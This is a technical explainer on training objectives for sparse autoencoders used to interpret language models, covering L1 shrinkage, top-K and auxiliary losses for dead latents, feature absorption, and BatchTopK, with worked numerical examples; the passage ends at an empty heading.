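# Training objectives for sparse autoencoders: top-K and nested reconstruction losses

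## What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to find out which concepts a larger network, usually a language model, represents at some point in its computation. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the language model computes a long list of numbers at that point. The autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model. OpenAI later trained an autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries on GPT-4.

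Engineers use "activations" for the internal numbers of both the language model and the autoencoder. Below, "input" means the vector from the language model, and "activation" means a number the autoencoder computes.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Studying a network by noting what makes each neuron active often fails, because a single neuron can be active on unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A high value on that neuron therefore gives very little information about the text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

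One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If few concepts occur at once, the small overlaps between their directions do little harm. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Nelson Elhage and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks with synthetic data. For large language models, it remains a hypothesis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when the concepts do not outnumber the neurons.

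If concepts lie along directions that cut across many neurons, an SAE can be trained to find those directions. This training relies on the assumption that a body of text contains very many concepts but any single token involves only a handful. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports that the method decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Each entry in the dictionary belongs to one unit of the autoencoder's hidden layer, called a latent. To interpret a latent, a person or another language model reads the tokens that activate it most and looks for what they share. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) list latents including "Arabic text", "Byzantine Empire" and "meningitis symptoms". They concede that simpler methods have beaten SAEs at detecting concepts that the researcher can name in advance, and argue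 that SAEs are valuable for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

### Encoder, decoder and reconstruction error

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the basic autoencoder in two lines:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The input x is a vector of d numbers. The encoder subtracts an offset b_pre, also d numbers long, and multiplies the result by W_enc, a matrix with n rows and d columns. Each row belongs to one of the n latents and measures how far the input points in a particular direction. The encoder then adds b_enc, a list of n more offsets, and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result is z, a list of n activations, one per latent, most of which should be zero.

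The decoder matrix W_dec has d rows and n columns. Column i, written w_i, is the decoder direction of latent i, and the n columns together are the dictionary. Multiplying out the second line gives

x̂ = b_pre + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₙwₙ

so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of dictionary directions, and the activations are the weights. The squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², is the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂ over the d coordinates. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets by gradient descent, in small steps that each lower the loss on a batch of tokens.

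An ordinary autoencoder has fewer latents than input dimensions, which forces it to compress. An SAE usually has many more latents than input dimensions, so a low reconstruction error doesn't by itself show that the latents are interpretable. For a d-dimensional input, an autoencoder with 2d latents, one for each direction along each coordinate axis, could copy every input exactly. Up to d latents would be active at once, and each would be as hard to interpret as the neuron it copied. The training objective therefore also needs to keep the number of active latents small.

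### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The older way to supply this ingredient is to add a penalty on the activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the activations, since none of them is negative, and λ is a positive number the researcher picks. A larger λ gives sparser activations and a worse reconstruction.

Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents than the sum of their activations. But a small change in an activation almost never changes the count, so, as Barez and colleagues explain, the derivative of the count is zero nearly everywhere and gradient descent can't use it. Gradient descent can reduce the sum, but the sum can fall without fewer latents being active. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers typically prevent this by fixing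 the length of each decoder direction at 1.

The sum is still an imperfect stand-in, because it charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence. Take a single latent whose direction matches the input perfectly, and let the input have length 1 along that direction. With activation a, the loss is

(a − 1)² + λa

Setting the derivative, 2(a − 1) + λ, to zero gives a = 1 − λ/2. For λ = 0.2 the best activation is 0.9, so the reconstruction is ten per cent too short even though the right latent is active and no other is needed. The loss at 0.9 is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, compared with 0.20 for an exact reconstruction. For an input of length g, the best activation is g − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every activation that stays above zero. At λ = 0.2, a true strength of 5 becomes 4.9, 0.2 is halved to 0.1, and anything up to 0.1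 becomes zero.

This effect is called shrinkage, or feature suppression, the name used in Wright and Sharkey's *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024). *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) states their general result as g − λd/2. Averaging the squared error over the d coordinates instead of summing it gives the extra factor d.

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in their 2024 preprint. They ran the encoder to find which latents were active, froze the decoder, and then searched for the positive activations of those latents that minimised the squared error. The improved activations were larger on average than the encoder's in autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, but not in top-K autoencoders, which keep the k largest activations and use no penalty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test.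 The adjustment raised the L1 autoencoder's activations by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of its reconstruction gap, but did not change the top-K autoencoder's mean activation.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the L1 term affects both which latents are active and how active they are. Some pressure is necessary to select the active latents, but the same pressure also shrinks their activations, which is unwanted. Researchers now use the L1 autoencoder mainly as a baseline. Barez and colleagues warn that when a newer method beats it, part of the gain may come from the absence of shrinkage rather than from a better dictionary.

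### How researchers score the result

Suppose three latents are active on the token "Lily" in a children's story: "female name" at 4.0, "subject of the sentence" at 1.5 and "start of a story" at 0.5. The number of active latents, L0, is 3 on this token. Published L0 figures are usually averages over many tokens.

A latent's rank on an input is its position when the active latents are sorted by activation, largest first. Here "female name" has rank 1 and "start of a story" has rank 3. A latent's rank can change with the input. On the word "she", "female name" might have rank 2 or be inactive.

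The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) puts the squared error on a common scale. It divides the total squared error by the error from always outputting the average input. An autoencoder that returned this average vector for "Lily", "the" and "ran" would score 1, and a perfect one would score 0. An FVU of 0.2 means the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variation between tokens. Some papers report the variance explained, which is 1 − FVU, and Gao and colleagues call the FVU "normalized MSE". Even when the FVU is small, replacing a model's internal vectors with their reconstructions can make the model perform much worse. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with their 16-million-latent autoencoder, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

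A dead latent has stopped activating entirely. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. For example, a latent may start out roughly aligned with semicolons. If other latents come to handle semicolons first, its activation may fall to zero on every token. ReLU passes no gradient at zero, so training to reduce the reconstruction error can no longer revive the latent. Up to 90% of latents died in their experiments without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest autoencoder with countermeasures.

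### Why a good score can hide a bad dictionary

A dictionary can reach an FVU of 0 with an L0 of 1 and still be useless. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder that uses one latent per input. If every direction in the d-dimensional space had its own latent, some latent would point exactly along any input, and an activation equal to the input's length would reproduce it. But "Lily" in one sentence and "Lily" in the next would activate different latents, and nothing in the dictionary would represent what the two have in common, or what either shares with "Sue".

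Real dictionaries are finite, but they can use extra latents in the same way. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if each concept has its own, and a red triangle then activates two of them. With 100 latents, one per combination, every coloured shape activates only one. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) use the term feature composition for cases where one latent stands for a combination of concepts that could each have had their own. An example from language is a latent for "Einstein". A second autoencoder, trained on the first one's decoder directions, broke it down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

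In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for a "starts with L" latent in an autoencoder for Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B and found two, one for tokens with a capital "L" and one for those with a small "l". They consider such a split fairly harmless, since both halves are easy to find. Bussmann and colleagues are more concerned, because if a latent for punctuation marks splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, the dictionary no longer contains the general concept, although the language model may well use it.

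Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent remains but fails to fire on some tokens it should detect. In another Gemma-2-2B autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with "S" and did so fairly well, but it didn't fire on the token "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about the same amount of that direction. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent's direction, switching that latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

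### A parent and a child

A small example shows why training favors absorption. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1. The parent direction p stands for "female name", and the child direction c stands for whatever distinguishes "Lily" from other female names. Since every "Lily" is a female name, c never occurs without p. The input is p with probability 1 − q and p + c with probability q, and the offset b_pre is zero.

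Dictionary A contains the directions p and c. Dictionary B contains p and (p + c)/√2, where dividing by √2 brings the length back to 1.

| Input | Probability | Activations in A | Activations in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (another female name) | 1 − q | p: 1, c: 0 | p: 1, (p + c)/√2: 0 |
| p + c ("Lily") | q | p: 1, c: 1 | p: 0, (p + c)/√2: √2 |
| Average L0 | | 1 + q | 1 |
| Average L1 norm | | 1 + q | 1 + 0.41q |

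Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs exactly, so their squared error is zero. Dictionary A is more readable, but dictionary B, the absorbed solution, is sparser by either count. A plain encoder can compute B's latents. The encoder row p − c sets the parent latent to 1 on the input p and to 1 − 1 = 0 on p + c, and the row √2·c sets the other latent to 0 on p and √2 on p + c.

Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this in which the absorbing direction is p + c, without rescaling. They also showed that training can move from A to B without the loss ever increasing. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (dictionary A) to 1 (dictionary B). On a "Lily" input, the parent's activation is 1 − δ, and the child latent has direction c + δp, scaled to length 1, and activation √(1 + δ²). The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the sum of the two activations falls steadily from 2 to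 √2 as δ increases.

They then trained an L1 autoencoder on synthetic data with four perpendicular features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbed pattern when one feature could occur only with another. When the strength of the parent feature varied from input to input, the parent latent fired weakly alongside the child instead of staying off. In one example it fired at 0.22, where its full value would have been 1.

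The names in the example come from an observed case in a small model trained on children's stories. Bussmann and colleagues found that a 300-latent autoencoder had a latent for "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a 1,000-latent autoencoder, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. Similarly, anyone who used the parent latent of dictionary B to search for female names would miss every "Lily", a share q of all the cases. The missing information is in the other latent, which points partly along p and fires at 1.41 where the parent would have fired at 1.

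## The top-K reconstruction loss

A top-K autoencoder keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents (L0) at k, so the loss needs no penalty on the activations.

### From handwritten digits to GPT-4

In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) studied how well a network could learn features using sparsity alone. Earlier sparse autoencoders combined special activation functions, random sampling and several kinds of penalty, which made it hard to tell which of these mattered. Makhzani and Frey's encoder is linear except that it keeps only the k largest hidden activations. They trained it on small images of handwritten digits and toys, and a classifier did better with its features than with those from several other methods of the time.

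The choice of k changed which features the hidden units learned. Units trained on digits learned very local features with k = 100 and longer strokes with k = 40, because fewer units then had to cover the whole digit.

Makhzani and Frey also proved a condition under which the k largest scores pick out the right units. Suppose an input really is a sum of k dictionary directions of length 1, with positive weights between z_min and z_max, and the encoder scores each direction by its overlap with the input. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary. The selection is certain to be correct if

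kμ ≤ z_min / (2 z_max)

For the three activations on "Lily" in the earlier example (4.0, 1.5 and 0.5), the condition requires μ to be at most 0.02. If all three were equal, μ could be as high as 0.17. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It still shows that selection is most fragile when a weak concept occurs beside a strong one.

Ten years later, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* applied the method to GPT-2 small and GPT-4. The encoder and the loss are

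z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

and the decoder is the same as in the ReLU autoencoder. Makhzani and Frey used a single matrix for encoding and decoding. Gao and colleagues use two, which start out aligned and then change separately. They leave out the encoder offset b_enc because it made no difference to the final error. Their code also applies a ReLU, with no visible effect on training, since the k largest scores are almost always positive.

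### One training step

In a small example, the input is x = (3, 1), the offset b_pre is zero, and at most k = 2 latents can be active. The dictionary has three latents, and each encoder row equals the matching decoder direction, as at the start of training.

| Latent | Direction | Score | Activation after top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 2.6 |

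The encoder computes the three scores, sorts them, keeps latents 1 and 3, and sets latent 2 to zero. The decoder adds 3 × (1, 0) and 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) to get x̂ = (4.56, 2.08). The error x − x̂ is (−1.56, −1.08), and the loss is 1.56² + 1.08² = 3.6.

For a kept latent i, the derivative of the loss with respect to its activation is −2 w_i·(x − x̂), which is 3.12 for latent 1 and 3.6 for latent 3. Both derivatives are positive, so gradient descent lowers both activations by changing each kept latent's encoder row in proportion to its derivative times x − b_pre. It also shifts each kept latent's decoder direction in proportion to z_i(x − x̂), and training then rescales the direction to length 1. Top-K autoencoders could do without this rescaling, because their loss has no sparsity penalty that longer decoder directions could help lower, but Gao and colleagues found that rescaling still lowered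 the error.

Latent 2 receives no gradient. Its activation is zero, so changing its decoder direction would leave x̂ unchanged. A small change to its encoder row would not raise its score enough to put it in the top two.

But latents 1 and 2 would have reproduced the input exactly, as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). Latents are selected by score, and latent 3 scores highly mostly because it overlaps with latent 1. Further training on this input won't necessarily correct the choice, because latents 1 and 3 can also reach zero error, at activations of 2.25 and 1.25, where the gradient is zero.

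A latent is dead if it never scores in the top k on any input. Unlike in a ReLU autoencoder, this can happen even if the latent's score is positive on every token.

### Dead latents and the auxiliary loss

Makhzani and Frey had already run into this problem with k = 15 on the digit images. Within the first few passes over the data, training assigned individual units to groups of similar images, much as a clustering algorithm would. Later passes strengthened those units and left the others unchanged. To address this, they started at k = 100, so that every unit had a fair chance of being selected, and lowered k steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

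Large dictionaries make the problem of dead latents worse. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues measured up to 90% dead latents in a two-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-2 small with k = 32. They also cite a 34-million-latent autoencoder from Anthropic in which only 12 million latents were alive. Dead latents waste computation and raise the reconstruction error, because the effective dictionary is smaller than the nominal one.

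They combined two remedies. The first is to start each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction. The second is an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which gives dead latents a task of their own: reconstructing whatever the live latents missed. In formulas,

e = x − x̂

ê = W_dec z_aux

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α L_aux

Here e is the error left by the main reconstruction. The list z_aux contains the activations of the k_aux dead latents with the highest scores on this input, and zeros everywhere else. Gao and colleagues typically set α to 1/32. They set k_aux to a power of two close to half the input dimension, such as 512 for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. Training was not very sensitive to these choices. The encoder has already computed the scores, so the extra term adds only about 10% to the computation.

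For example, suppose the dictionary above contained only latents 1 and 3, with k = 1 and latent 3 dead. Latent 1 reconstructs (3, 0) and leaves the error e = (0, 1). Latent 3 reconstructs this error as 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), which is too long and points in the wrong direction. The gradient of L_aux shrinks latent 3's activation and turns its direction towards (0, 1), the part of the input that latent 1 can't reconstruct. On inputs where that part is large, latent 3 may then have a large enough activation to enter the top k and train through the main loss again.

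With both remedies, the 16-million-latent GPT-4 autoencoder ended up with 7% dead latents, which is still more than a million. The difference between this and the 90% figure can't be attributed to the remedies alone, because the two figures come from different models and dictionary sizes. In tests on GPT-2 small, which did measure the remedies' effect, the auxiliary loss and the aligned start together accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents.

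Later work has kept the auxiliary loss with small changes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, scales the loss down when fewer than k_aux latents are dead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) extends it to a model that shares one budget across several layers by running the same pooled selection over only the dead latents.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) treats the error e as a fixed target in L_aux, so the auxiliary gradient reaches only the chosen dead latents and the shared offset b_pre. Otherwise, training could lower L_aux by changing the live latents to leave an error that is easier for the dead latents to fit. At most 3 of the 16,384 latents in any of the paper's runs were dead at the recorded checkpoints.

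The auxiliary loss can be left out. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 autoencoders on the open model Llama-3.1-8B without it and reported that dead latents were rarely an issue. Like Makhzani and Frey, they gradually lowered the number of active latents, going from the input dimension to k over the first 10% of training. With k fixed from the start, some latents did not fire until halfway through training.

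### Comparison with ReLU, ProLU and Gated autoencoders

Gao and colleagues compared top-K with the L1-penalised ReLU autoencoder and with two designs meant to avoid shrinkage in other ways. ProLU sets every score below a learned threshold to zero and leaves higher scores unchanged. The threshold has no usable gradient, so training uses an approximate one. A Gated autoencoder uses one computation to choose the active latents and another to set their activations.

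On GPT-2 small with 32,768 latents, top-K had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated. Its advantage over ReLU grew with the number of latents. A second test replaced GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. With 131,072 latents, top-K did better on this test than all the other methods, including Gated. Even when two autoencoders had the same reconstruction error, the top-K one harmed predictions less. The GPT-4 runs gave similar results, though the researchers are less confident in them.

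Dead latents don't explain the difference, because the other autoencoders had no more of them than the top-K autoencoders did. Every ProLU autoencoder trained with one of the two approximate gradients ended up with an L0 below 25, so the comparison has no data from that variant at higher L0 values.

Gao and colleagues also tested the latents themselves. They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising a language, and measured how well the best single latent could solve each. Top-K latents generally did better than ReLU latents. A second test used an automatic method to describe each latent by short token patterns. The patterns accounted for over 1.5 times as large a share of the activations for top-K latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false alarms. One likely reason is that top-K selection removes many weak activations, which are often unrelated to a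 latent's main concept.

### Why top-K does not shrink activations

Under the L1 penalty, a latent's best activation fell short of the true value by λ/2. There is a general version of this result that also covers top-K. Multiply the whole encoder by a number c slightly above or below 1. Every activation changes by the factor c, but their order stays the same, so the same k latents remain active. At the end of training, no such change can lower the loss, and the derivative with respect to c must be zero at c = 1. For the top-K loss this gives

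average of (x − x̂)·(x̂ − b_pre) = 0

If the reconstructions were systematically too short, the error would point the same way as the reconstruction, and their average inner product would be positive. With an L1 penalty, the same calculation shows that this average equals λ/2 times the average L1 norm of the latent activations at the optimum, so the reconstructions are too short.

This agrees with the refinement test described earlier, in which re-optimising the activations raised them on average under the L1 penalty but not under top-K. Individual top-K activations still changed in both directions, and Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction improved noticeably. Activations can be wrong on individual inputs even when the errors average to zero, and a single matrix multiplication followed by a sort can't compute the best activations for every input.

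The test also helps to explain top-K's advantage over the ReLU autoencoder. Refinement corrects shrinkage, but in these experiments it closed only part of the gap, so the rest must come from which latents were active or from the dictionary itself. In the 2026 repetition of the test, refinement closed almost the whole gap, so the share due to shrinkage seems to depend on the set-up.

### How the error depends on n and k

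Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the fraction of variance unexplained by GPT-4 autoencoders trained to convergence, with n latents, of which k are active per input. The formula adds two terms. The first falls as a power of n, and falls faster when k is larger. The second declines slowly as k grows but doesn't depend on n, so enlarging the dictionary can't reduce the unexplained fraction below it.

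With 131,072 latents and k = 32, the FVU predicted by their formula is 0.42, of which the floor makes up 0.20. Using eight times as many latents at the same k lowers the predicted FVU to 0.36. Keeping 131,072 latents and raising k to 128 lowers it to 0.34. Doubling the number of latents cuts the part above the floor by 11% at k = 32 and by 14% at k = 128.

The floor surprised the researchers, since a sufficiently large autoencoder can reproduce any input. They guess that the inputs contain a noise-like component with little or no structure, which a dictionary can learn only very slowly. The formula also stops working as k approaches the input dimension, where reconstruction becomes trivial.

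A larger k lowers the error, but its effect on the latents is mixed. In the GPT-2 autoencoders, token patterns described the latents less well as k rose. But switching off a single latent affected fewer of the model's predictions, and single latents solved the classification tasks better up to a point. At k = 512, with 768 input dimensions, these gains reversed. Many latents were active on a large share of tokens, and the researchers found them noticeably less interpretable.

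The budget is also the same for every token, whether a comma or a technical term. Gao and colleagues call this "likely suboptimal" and would rather constrain only the average across tokens, as BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders do.

### What the loss leaves undecided

The loss compares x with the sum of the k terms z_i w_i. It contains nothing about the individual terms, so any two ways of dividing the same sum have the same loss. The input (3, 1) has many exact solutions with at most two active latents:

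| Active directions | Activations | Squared error | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 2.25 and 1.25 | 0 | 3.5 |
| (2, −1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5 | 2.24 and 2.24 | 0 | 4.47 |
| (3, 1)/√10 alone | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 |

In the first solution one latent contributes most of the reconstruction, in the third two latents contribute equally, and in the fourth a single latent produces all of it. An L1 penalty would rank the four solutions, though not necessarily by readability. The top-K loss with k = 2 is the same for all four.

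A real dictionary has to reconstruct millions of inputs with the same directions. This rules out most alternatives, because directions that suit one input may be useless for another. But where concepts regularly occur together, several dictionaries can remain equally good.

The parent-and-child example is such a case. "Lily" makes up a share q of the inputs. On these inputs, dictionary A needs two latents (for p and c), while dictionary B needs one (for p + c). With k = 1, dictionary A can reproduce only one of the two parts. The missing part has length 1, so the squared error is 1 on these inputs and q on average over all inputs. Dictionary B needs only one latent on every input, so it makes no error.

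| | Average loss of A | Average loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | q | 0 |
| k = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| k = 2, with an unrelated third concept | qs | 0 |

With k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs perfectly, so the loss does not favour the readable one. The last row adds a third concept of strength 1, which is perpendicular to the others, has its own latent in both dictionaries, and occurs independently on a share s of the inputs. When it coincides with "Lily", dictionary A needs three latents but can use only two, so it loses one part, while dictionary B needs only two. Top-K therefore encourages absorption because it limits the number of active latents. Merging a parent with its child frees one of the k latents for another concept, which lowers the loss whenever an input involves more concepts than k.

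The same holds for partial absorption. Let δ run from 0 (dictionary A) to 1 (dictionary B), as before. With k = 1, the child latent contributes c + δp on "Lily", so the reconstruction is missing (1 − δ)p. The average loss is q(1 − δ)², which falls smoothly to zero, so gradient descent can follow it to dictionary B. With k = 2, the reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so the top-K loss is flat along this path, whereas the L1 loss declined steadily. The result of training then depends on the starting point and the rest of the data.

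If the loss allows several solutions, autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values should learn partly different dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-K autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They searched the other 95 for each decoder direction of one reference autoencoder, counting a match when the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a direction reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. Most directions reappeared in nearly all of them, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

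The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction, and much less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency.

The unstable directions differed from run to run but lay in much the same lower-dimensional region of the input space. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs often describe a shared region with different sets of directions. We would expect this from a loss that scores only the sum, but it doesn't prove that the loss is the cause, since gradient descent can also stop at different imperfect solutions even when one of them is better.

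*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that wider dictionaries agree less between runs. With 512 latents, 91.8% of directions had a counterpart in an autoencoder trained from another seed, compared with 87.0% at 4,096 latents and 54.5% at 32,768. The widest autoencoders also used k = 64 instead of 32, so dictionary size may not explain the whole drop.

### Adding a sparsity penalty to top-K

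One response is to add a term to the loss that does distinguish between these solutions. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, tested two such penalties. Both act on the activations after the ReLU but before the top-K selection, and the full objective is

reconstruction loss + α L_aux + λR

The first version of R sums the activations that the top-K selection will discard. The ordinary loss does not constrain these activations, so a latent can score just below the cutoff on thousands of unrelated images without increasing the loss. Penalising them pushes a latent to score highly where it is among the top k and close to zero elsewhere. The kept activations are not penalised, which avoids the shrinkage caused by the ordinary L1 penalty.

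The second version divides the L1 norm of the activations by their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. This penalty favours uneven activations, and doubling every activation leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't favour small ones. For the four solutions in the table above, the ratio is 1.26, 1.36, 1.41 and 1. It is highest for the solution with two equal activations and lowest for the one with a single active latent.

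Both penalties apply only to latents that reach the top k for at least one input in the current batch. A latent outside this group gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so a penalty would push its score down with nothing to push it back up. When Jacquier and colleagues removed this restriction, the number of dead latents rose in nearly every configuration. In the worst case it went from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

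The experiments used inputs from three image models (CLIP, SigLIP2 and a vision transformer trained with class labels) instead of language models, and two image collections, ImageNet and Open Images. With k at 32, 64 or 128, this made 18 configurations, each trained with three random seeds. Each configuration used the λ that gave the highest monosemanticity score on validation images without making the reconstruction worse.

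The monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. The discard penalty raised the average score in all 18 configurations, and the ratio penalty did so in all but two, where it fell marginally. These results for k = 32 show how much the size of the gain varied:

| Image model and data | Plain top-K | Penalty on discarded activations | Ratio penalty |
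|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Open Images | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.265 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |

Reconstruction stayed about the same with the first penalty and often improved slightly with the second.

This comparison favours the penalised models because the researchers tuned λ on the same kind of score that they report. The score also measures similarity using the same image model that produced the autoencoder's training vectors. A check on ImageNet avoids both problems by using human-assigned class labels. For the vision transformer at k = 32, the average share of a latent's activating images that belonged to its most common class rose from 24% to 38% with the first penalty and to 31% with the second. The other image models showed smaller gains.

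The two penalties had different effects on the strongest activations. Jacquier and colleagues sorted the activations on each image from largest to smallest and averaged each rank across images. The discard penalty left the top k almost unchanged and suppressed the ones below. The ratio penalty made the largest activation much larger and the rest fall off faster. With only a few of the highest-ranked latents kept, the autoencoders trained with the ratio penalty reconstructed the input better than the plain ones, and a classifier needed fewer of their latents to recognise the image.

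Such concentration doesn't always improve readability. On "Lily", dictionary A has activations of 1 and 1, giving a ratio of 1.41, while dictionary B has a single activation and a ratio of 1. With k = 2, the plain top-K loss is the same for both, so the ratio penalty would favor absorption. The change would not show up in the monosemanticity score, because a latent that fires only on "Lily" and a "female name" latent that fires on every female name except "Lily" are both perfectly consistent.

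## Setting the budget per token, per batch or by threshold

Gao and colleagues criticised the fixed budget per token in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, and researchers have two common ways to relax it. BatchTopK autoencoders share one budget among all the tokens in a training batch. JumpReLU autoencoders give each latent a threshold and activate the latent whenever its score exceeds that threshold.

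### One budget for a whole batch

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) sets the budget per batch. For a batch of B tokens, the encoder keeps the B × k largest activations across all the tokens and sets the rest to zero. The average number of active latents per token is still k, but a single token can have more or fewer. The loss is the squared error plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents.

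Suppose a batch contains only "Lily" and "the", and k = 2. Either method then keeps four activations in total.

| Token | Scores | Kept by top-K | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lily" | 4.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 4.0, 1.5 | 4.0, 1.5, 0.5 |
| "the" | 1.2, 0.3 | 1.2, 0.3 | 1.2 |

If the decoder directions are perpendicular and the scores are exact, dropping an activation of size a adds a² to the squared error. Top-K drops the 0.5 on "Lily", for an error of 0.25. BatchTopK drops the 0.3 on "the", for an error of 0.09. Under these conditions, no other choice of four activations gives a lower total error than BatchTopK's. Real decoder directions overlap, so BatchTopK's choice isn't guaranteed to be the best in practice.

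Pooling also makes the overall size of a token's scores matter. Doubling the scores on "the" to 2.4 and 0.6 would not change which latents are active under top-K, but under BatchTopK the 0.6 would displace the 0.5 on "Lily". The budget therefore goes to tokens with strong activations, which aren't necessarily the tokens that involve the most concepts. A token can lose its highest-ranked latent if enough other scores in the batch are higher.

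### Why inference needs a fixed threshold

With pooled selection, a latent may be active on a word in one batch and inactive on the same word in another, which is one reason not to use the method after training. *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs*, the blog post that introduced it, gives another: training batches mix tokens from many texts, whereas tokens at inference often come from the same text and activate related latents.

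Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the pooled selection with a single threshold θ for all latents. They find the smallest positive activation that the selection keeps in each of several batches, and set θ to the average of these minimums. In the example above, the minimum is 0.5. If a second batch gave 0.4, θ would be 0.45, and "Lily" would keep its three latents and "the" would keep its one, regardless of the other tokens in the batch.

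In the blog post's tests, the threshold worked slightly better than pooled selection, probably because the cutoff in each batch is a noisy version of the same threshold. But a fixed threshold no longer guarantees an average of k active latents, and more will be active on text with stronger activations than the calibration data. Applying pooled selection to an autoencoder trained with ordinary top-K gave poor results.

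### Results on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 3,072 to 24,576 latents, and on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents. They trained each one on a billion tokens, with k set to 16, 32 or 64. At k = 32, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than top-K on both models, and its reconstructions degraded the models' predictions less. The advantage also held at the other values of k and, on GPT-2, largely held across dictionary sizes.

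The number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. About one token in 128 had very few, which matches the frequency of the marker that opens each 128-token sequence. The marker comes before any text, so there is little to reconstruct. A top-K autoencoder would still use its full budget of K latents there.

These results cover only reconstruction. The researchers expected the latents to be about as interpretable as top-K latents, but did not test whether people could interpret them.

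### A learned threshold for each latent

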